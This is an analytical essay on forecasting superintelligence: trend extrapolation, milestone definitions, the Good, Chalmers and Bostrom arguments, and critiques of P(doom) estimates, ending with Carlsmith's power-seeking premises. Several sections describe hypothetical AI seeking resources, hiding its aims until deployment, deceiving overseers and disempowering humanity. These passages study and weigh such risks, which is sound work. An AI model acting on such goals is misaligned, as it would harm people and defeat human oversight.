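# Can Current AI Trends Be Extrapolated to Superintelligence Within a Few Years?

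## What is being predicted and how a trend is extended

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human experts in virtually all cognitive work. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can predict when it will arrive. Some forecasters measure how fast AI systems have been improving and extend the trend to estimate a year, and some of them also estimate the probability that the result will be a catastrophe for humanity. Other specialists accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but do not believe anyone can predict its arrival date from a trend.

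The disagreement sharpened in November 2026, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After months of studying how much the developer Anthropic was speeding up its research with its own AI, METR estimated that progress there was running at about twice the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded, largely from this estimate, that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, started from the same findings and judged superintelligence by the end of that year unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. They all accepted that Anthropic had sped up but disagreed about how far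 the speed-up would take AI.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Public discussion often merges the danger of superintelligence, the date of its arrival and the probability of a catastrophe by that date.

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous is about what very capable systems would do and whether people could control them, so it would be equally strong or weak if the technology were a century away. The evidence for it comes from reasoning about goals and power and from experiments on how existing systems behave, and rising test scores neither support nor weaken it.

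A dated forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated time. The evidence for forecasts of superintelligence consists of measurements of AI capabilities, growth in inputs such as computing power, models of how research advances, and the record of earlier forecasts. When superintelligence will arrive is a separate question from whether its effects will be good, so a person can be confident that it will arrive by 2030 and still expect it to turn out well.

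Estimating the probability of catastrophe by a given date requires both of these, as well as estimates of how likely safeguards are to fail, how governments and companies would react, and how quickly a hostile or careless system could do physical harm. People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their P(doom), and they often give it without a date.

News coverage can easily merge these claims. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. That claim gives an outcome and a date but no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with it. Lifland and Halstead's organization, the AI Futures Project, later saw its own forecasts misreported when it revised its estimates of when certain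 AI milestones would arrive. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the resulting headlines, including "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The newspaper applied the revised dates to human extinction, but they were for AI capabilities.

Even careful writers use "timelines" to mean several things. Mowshowitz distinguishes six events it may refer to: the development of an AI with particular capabilities, some impact on the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, the removal of humans from AI research, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. The earliest could come years before the last, which might never happen.

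### The chain from a trend to a catastrophe

Most forecasts of near-term catastrophe predict the same sequence of events. A measured trend in AI abilities continues until AI can do AI research. Automated research then speeds up progress, which leads to superintelligence, which causes a catastrophe. A METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, makes the early steps conditional on recent trends holding. If they do, AI agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade, and some economic models then predict that many years of progress at the current rate would happen within months.

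Each link can fail separately. The trend may flatten, or the tests behind it may not measure the skills that research requires. Automated researchers may have to wait for experiment compute, the computing power that labs use to test ideas. An AI that excels at AI research may lack the data to excel at other work, and Tadepalli thinks people with short and long timelines disagree most about this link. METR's evidence concerned the automation of AI research, so Tadepalli thinks it should not change the mind of anyone who already doubted that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. People might also control a superintelligence or decide not to build one.

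In probability terms, the chance of a catastrophe by some date along this route is a product:

P(research automated) × P(progress speeds up, given that) × P(superintelligence, given both) × P(catastrophe, given all three)

Each factor refers to events before the same date. A forecaster who gives every link 80% arrives at 41%, and one who gives every link 50% arrives at about 6%, so moderate disagreements about each link produce very different totals. The product covers only this route, and superintelligence might come without a prior stage of automated research. The links also depend on one another, because a world in which AI learns research quickly is probably one in which it learns other things quickly too. Multiplying them as if they were independent would therefore give too low a figure. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes a forecasting model that includes such a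 dependence. In 17% of its simulations, improvement after full automation accelerated at least as steeply as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model. Among simulations in which AI surpassed human programmers by 2027, the share was 35%, partly because of the built-in correlation.

### Which milestone

The November 2026 forecasts mostly concern two milestones short of superintelligence. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI that a company would prefer, working without humans, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It must write all the code and have what forecasters call research taste, which is skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It does not need to be good at law or medicine.

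A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or surpasses the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the AI Futures Project's test, a system placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs on half of the country's AI computing power, but it does not have to do them all at once.

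Superintelligence is a later stage in the same model, beginning when the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Not everyone keeps to these distinctions. Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz applies the word even to a SAR.

The choice of milestone matters less if the milestones follow one another quickly, but the gaps between them are uncertain. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes the acceleration faded until more computing power became available.

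Surveys show a larger effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Economic deployment takes time after invention, but the two questions are similar enough that a 69-year gap casts some doubt on how firmly respondents held either view. Sarma and colleagues also report that estimates shift by ten to fifteen years depending on whether respondents are asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year at which the probability reaches a given level.

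Better definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One reason is that they interpret the data differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, when Erdil was arguing for a wait of several decades. They differed crucially over how far progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can be used to judge progress towards human-level AI.

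### How to extend a trend

Forecasters predict several different quantities. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and AECI is Anthropic's internal version of it. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, and it is smaller than labor uplift because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated very roughly that AI would have to make researchers ten times faster to keep overall progress at double speed. Some forecasters also extend the trend in AI companies' revenue.

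Many of these quantities have grown exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth curves ever more steeply upward. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, so the step from one hour to two looks as large as the step from four hours to eight, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. The forecaster finds the straight line closest to the measured points and extends it into the future. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

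The same thing in symbols: if a quantity now stands at x₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at x₀ × 2^(t/d), and it reaches a threshold X after d × log₂(X/x₀) months. METR's older estimate for time horizons was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data for 2026, put the recent pace at about ten times a year, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months. (ECI is already a logarithmic sort of scale, and forecasters usually extend it in points per year.)

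The formula gives a date only once a threshold is chosen, and nobody knows what the threshold should be for time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-authored the model, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether that would require a horizon of a hundred years. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings, which would take six years at the older pace and about three at the recent one.

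In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from early 2026 that started from the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so extending the long-run trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might recently have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Both bounds are a factor of about 1.6 from the median, so the range is nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

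Extrapolation extends a fitted curve beyond the range of the data, on the assumption that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it. Shortages of chips, money or energy could slow the growth. AI that speeds up research could make it superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. Such a change can be hard to see on a chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) plotted the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale and got what looked like a fairly straight line. But revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, so the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Todd attributed much of this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. A shift like this can speed up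 total growth even if each company grows at a constant rate.

### How to read a forecast

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

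When a distribution is skewed like this, the single most likely year, or mode, usually falls before the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, took its title from Kokotajlo's mode. By then, Kokotajlo's median for the runaway phase of AI progress had moved to 2028, and other team members had later medians. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of plausible futures would move faster. Several newspapers later overstated how far the forecast had slipped because they compared the old mode with a new median, as the AI Futures Project pointed out.

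A forecast can be stated as a probability by a date or as a median date. Lifland and colleagues, for example, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A probability by a date can't be worked out from a median alone, because someone whose median is 2030 might put the chance before 2028 at 5% or at 40%.

Their forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by some date if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Conditional forecasts help governments see what a policy might change, and Sarma and colleagues recommend more of them, but they are harder to check afterwards. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post. If one happened and 2027 passed without a SAR, nobody could tell from that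 whether the forecast had been right.

### The main positions

Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues extend current trends and expect AI research to be automated within a year or so, with much broader abilities following quickly. Tadepalli and other doubters agree that progress has sped up, but they attribute less of the speedup to AI or expect obstacles between automated research and superintelligence. Some people who consider superintelligence very dangerous think no one can predict its arrival date from a trend. Other critics regard a numerical P(doom) as an impression expressed as a number. Much of the disagreement is about what the measurements measure, which curve fits them, how much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether automated research would lead to superintelligence.

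## The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it comes

The argument begins with an idea decades older than the trends forecasters now extend. The statistician I. J. Good presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

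Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers, among others, later quoted the passage without this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* gives it in full. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and it is not mainly a warning.

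### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist before long.
2. Once it exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Once that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. Superintelligence will therefore exist before too long.

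Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries. Chalmers thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after" but chose decades to be cautious. Every step is also qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

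Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people will probably learn to emulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. His second premise, that human-level AI would lead to more intelligent AI, depends on how people reach human level. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent, but engineers who had reached human level through machine learning could probably improve the algorithm and train it further.

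The third premise depends on the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He considered this the most crucial assumption and described how it might fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticized the thesis at length.

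None of this shows that superintelligence would be harmful. Chalmers listed both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results.

### Why a superintelligence might do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning about harm in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system could have much of this skill even if its only final goal were to calculate the digits of pi.

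Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not necessarily discover what is right and want to do it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, he argued, a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy.

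According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might never stop pursuing it. If it wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep using spare resources to check that it had made 32. Humans could get in the way of such a system, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom warned that it might cooperate with people only while cooperation served its goal, and then turn on them.

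Bostrom acknowledged that the thesis has limits. The case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a single superintelligence with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent that faced similarly powerful competitors, or that could acquire resources only with great difficulty, might not find expansion worthwhile.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added an argument about how companies make AI. They describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted", as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which favored creatures that survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream.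 Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with strange goals that appear only in new circumstances. They also argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and that safety methods would have to work the first time, because people can test them only on AIs too weak to kill everyone.

### The premises together

The table combines these arguments into one. None of the writers defended every line in exactly this form.

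| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Machines far more intelligent than people are physically possible. | Possibility |
| People will build one unless something prevents it. | Time, but only "eventually" or "within centuries" |
| Human-level AI will lead to superintelligence within decades. | Time, counted from an unknown starting date |
| A superintelligence could have almost any final goal. | Possibility |
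| Current training methods would probably give it goals that nobody intended. | Tendency |
| Most goals would give it reason to take resources and remove threats. | Tendency |
| It would probably win a conflict with humanity. | Tendency |
| **Conclusion:** if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, a catastrophe is likely. | Conditional, with no date |

The claims about possibility show only that the danger cannot be dismissed outright. Knowing that a superintelligence could have almost any goal is not enough to estimate how often training would produce a dangerous one. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claims about tendency, especially the claim about training methods.

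### Why no date follows

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an "easy call" that superintelligence would end in disaster and a "hard call" when it will arrive. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes two examples of easy calls from their introduction: a person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody can say which numbers will be drawn, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace each molecule. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first test was six years away.

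The argument is mostly about the last link in the chain of probabilities set out earlier, the chance of a catastrophe once superintelligence exists. Suppose two people accept every premise and put that chance at 80%. Both are certain that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but one thinks it has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year and the other thinks 20%. If catastrophe follows quickly, the chance of one within ten years is about 8% on the first estimate and 71% on the second. Nothing in the table supports one figure over the other.

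Chalmers did offer dates, but he based them on other evidence. The history of AI suggested that software was the main obstacle, so he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. These estimates do not determine an annual probability. A 50% chance spread evenly over 90 years is about 0.8% a year, but that chance could also fall almost entirely in the second half of the century.

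To predict when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster also needs a trend that is likely to continue, a threshold for superintelligence and an estimate of whether people will intervene. Yudkowsky used some of these in a 1996 essay that extrapolated the growth in computing speed to predict a singularity by 2021, but later marked the essay obsolete and abandoned the estimate. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict doom for a formal model.

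The danger also depends on when superintelligence arrives, since the conclusion applies only to methods like today's. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* considers the possibility that superintelligence is a century away, by which time people might have much better ways to control it. In that case, the 80% in the example should be lower for later arrival dates, and applying a near-term estimate to every later year would overstate the danger.

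### From "eventually" to "soon"

People who find the general argument convincing can easily come to feel that superintelligence must be close. Good's paper contained both the argument and a forecast. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), and expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks, so Good seems to have been right about the method but wrong about the date.

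The failed forecast and the idea of an intelligence explosion are independent, so the failure does not refute the idea, and the idea did not support the forecast. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky's bad record is a reason to distrust his dates, but the premises in the table have to be judged separately.

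Kraus reports a more recent version of the inference, in which Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence because AI company executives plan to build it, AI could automate AI research, and physics does not forbid it. These are good reasons to expect an attempt, but they do not show how much work remains.

The word "soon" adds to the confusion because it can refer to when a machine starts improving or to how fast it then improves. Overcoming Bias' *When Is “Soon”?*, a response to Chalmers, contrasts his paper's "within centuries" with a scenario that Yudkowsky favored, in which a machine in a basement might become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. The weekend is how long the machine would take to improve once it started, which could be in 2027 or 2227.

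### From "no date can be given" to "not soon"

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against the opposite mistake of treating the lack of a date as evidence of a long wait. Their website cites a 1903 *New York Times* article which suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. The website also cites Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users estimated in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. Their estimate moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that.

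These examples show that forecasts can be much too late. But Good's forecast was too early, and Chalmers described the history of AI as a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Neither set of examples shows how far away superintelligence is now. Someone who concludes from this uncertainty that nothing will happen in the next five years is still making a very confident forecast about a specific period.

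Astral Codex Ten's review goes further. It grants that a skeptic can multiply the probabilities of many uncertain steps, each of which might fail or take decades, but says it is hard to get the chance of the full disaster within ten years below 5–10%. It shows no calculation, and the figure needs its own evidence about timing because uncertainty alone does not set a minimum probability.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

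Many reviewers accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous but not that disaster was nearly certain. Astral Codex Ten estimates MIRI's probability that AI will wipe out humanity at 95–99% and puts its own below 25%. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that they would choose to. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would go extinct.

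Kraus calls the authors' confidence premature because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would succeed, or how the world will change before one exists. Engineers can pause AI training, test the results and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sudden break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI might help make the next one safer. But Kraus thinks it is also too early to conclude that the skeptics are right.

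The lottery comparison has a related weakness. People can confidently predict that a ticket will lose because they know that almost all tickets do. Being equally confident of disaster would require knowing that almost all the goals that training could produce are fatal to humans. Bostrom's theses don't establish this, and the comparison with evolution draws on a single case.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments can't wait for certainty about the date, since there may be no clear warning until it is too late to act. They want an international treaty to halt research that could lead to superintelligence. In his earlier essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines people learning that aliens will land in thirty years. He argues that they should work out what had to start now, and that anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should be able to produce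 a schedule. Quirk thinks the exact risk hardly matters either, because a 10% chance of extinction is as good a reason not to build superintelligence as a 90% chance.

That is a persuasive reason to prepare, but an immediate halt has drawbacks, and Astral Codex Ten explains why people are wary of drastic action against speculative disasters. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilization of millions of people, and the predicted catastrophe never came. Governments need some idea of how likely superintelligence is to arrive before their safeguards are ready, though they don't need to know the year. If a treaty would take ten years to negotiate and enforce, the most important probability is that of superintelligence arriving within the next ten years.

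## The objection that predictions of doom rest on unquantified impressions

The probabilities that governments use for floods, epidemics and asteroid strikes come from records of past events or from models checked against data. A P(doom) usually comes from neither. Critics say that a figure such as 10% therefore makes a worry sound like a measurement. This criticism does not imply that AI is safe or that its progress will slow down.

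### Cowen's demand for a model

In May 2023 the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk. He had asked well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world, and concluded that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". His request to people who fear AI was "Show us your models." He said that people who worry about COVID or climate change can point to many models. A skeptic may dislike those models but can inspect their assumptions and compare their results with data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes the main passages.

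In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen reproduces the episode's summary, according to which people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

A simple epidemic model shows what Cowen had in mind. It uses the number of infected people, how often they infect others and how long they stay infectious to predict next week's cases. If the prediction is wrong, someone has to change the model. A person who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 has made no prediction about next week or next year, so almost nothing that happens before then can show the estimate to be wrong.

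One reader of the forum post built a toy model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become worse aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader reported that Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader, who had a low opinion of AI risk research, argued that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". That warning is fair, because expressing a guess as an equation doesn't make it more accurate.

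According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, Cowen and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures have signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. Cowen's challenge was not a prediction that AI would stagnate.

### Where a probability could come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", developed the objection in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind forecasts of AI risk as an academic activity, but they object to basing policy on them. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, so it needs a probability that someone can justify to a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify one: from past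 events, from a theory, or from the forecaster's own judgment.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. No reference class is exactly right, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction through AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

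Records of harm from existing AI are not enough to quantify the risk. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe only today's technology, and people are worried about future technology.

A good theory can make up for missing records, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use their sizes and frequencies to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this extrapolation, though it goes far beyond the observed range, because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people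 govern it. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than asteroid physics, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

The remaining basis for such predictions is judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer,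 such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

### Why a good record may not help

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a judgment but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies this trust when the forecast is about extinction. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different question, and the usual scoring methods barely detect when forecasters exaggerate very small risks.

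They illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. It would take around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure.

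The example is sound, but it applies to disputes between 1% and almost nothing. A forecaster who gave 10% to events that happened 1% of the time would look poorly calibrated after about a hundred such questions. The more important problem is that nobody has enough similar questions to test a P(doom) of 10% or 30%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in AI safety circles. They don't examine possible reasons for underestimates in the same detail, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

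Even a sincere estimate can mislead the people who use it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a P(doom) of only 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

### Uncertainty is not safety

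In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accused Cowen of a different mistake. Cowen had argued in a blog essay that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander summarized the reasoning as nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine.

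Alexander tried to strengthen the argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't either. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and humanity has survived them all. But Alexander also counted about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one and, in his telling, wiped it out each time. The first reference class gives a risk near 0% and the second near 100%. Alexander and the two skeptics agree that past frequencies don't settle the question.

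Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander replied with the example of a huge alien starship approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was to kill everybody, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%. If it did, thinking of another hundred harmless motives would halve the risk.

This does not address Cowen's argument that destruction is easy to describe, while the many adjustments a society makes to cope with a new technology are hard to imagine in advance. As a result, he argued, people who think about the future for long enough tend to become more pessimistic. His argument is a reason to distrust high estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

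Alexander's own figure was 33%, higher than the one in the later book review, and he didn't show in the post how he reached it. He also wrote that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. He didn't apply this rule to AI, where it would fail because it would give 50% both to extinction by 2030 and to extinction by 2100, leaving no chance of extinction in the seventy years between.

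Another critic answered the demand for a model by imagining someone warning, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a ground sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. There was no rising count of sloths killed by apes to extrapolate. To explain the danger, the person would have had to tell a speculative story about apes inventing weapons, which Cowen would presumably not have accepted as a model.

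The example shows that a real danger can exist without a trend or a testable model. But it doesn't explain how a sloth could have distinguished that story from all the others about animals that never became a threat, and it would not have helped anyone estimate the size of the risk or when it would arrive.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Cowen was wrong that nobody had published a model, if a chain of probabilities counts as one. Joseph Carlsmith had set out such a chain two years earlier in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and asked how likely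 they were, by 2070, to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). In the table, each probability is conditional on all earlier premises being true, and each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that point.

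| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
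| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because a system would need particular motives to hide its aims until deployment, and developers would be looking for deception. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. But he had no calculation that led from these reasons to 40% rather than 20% or 60%.

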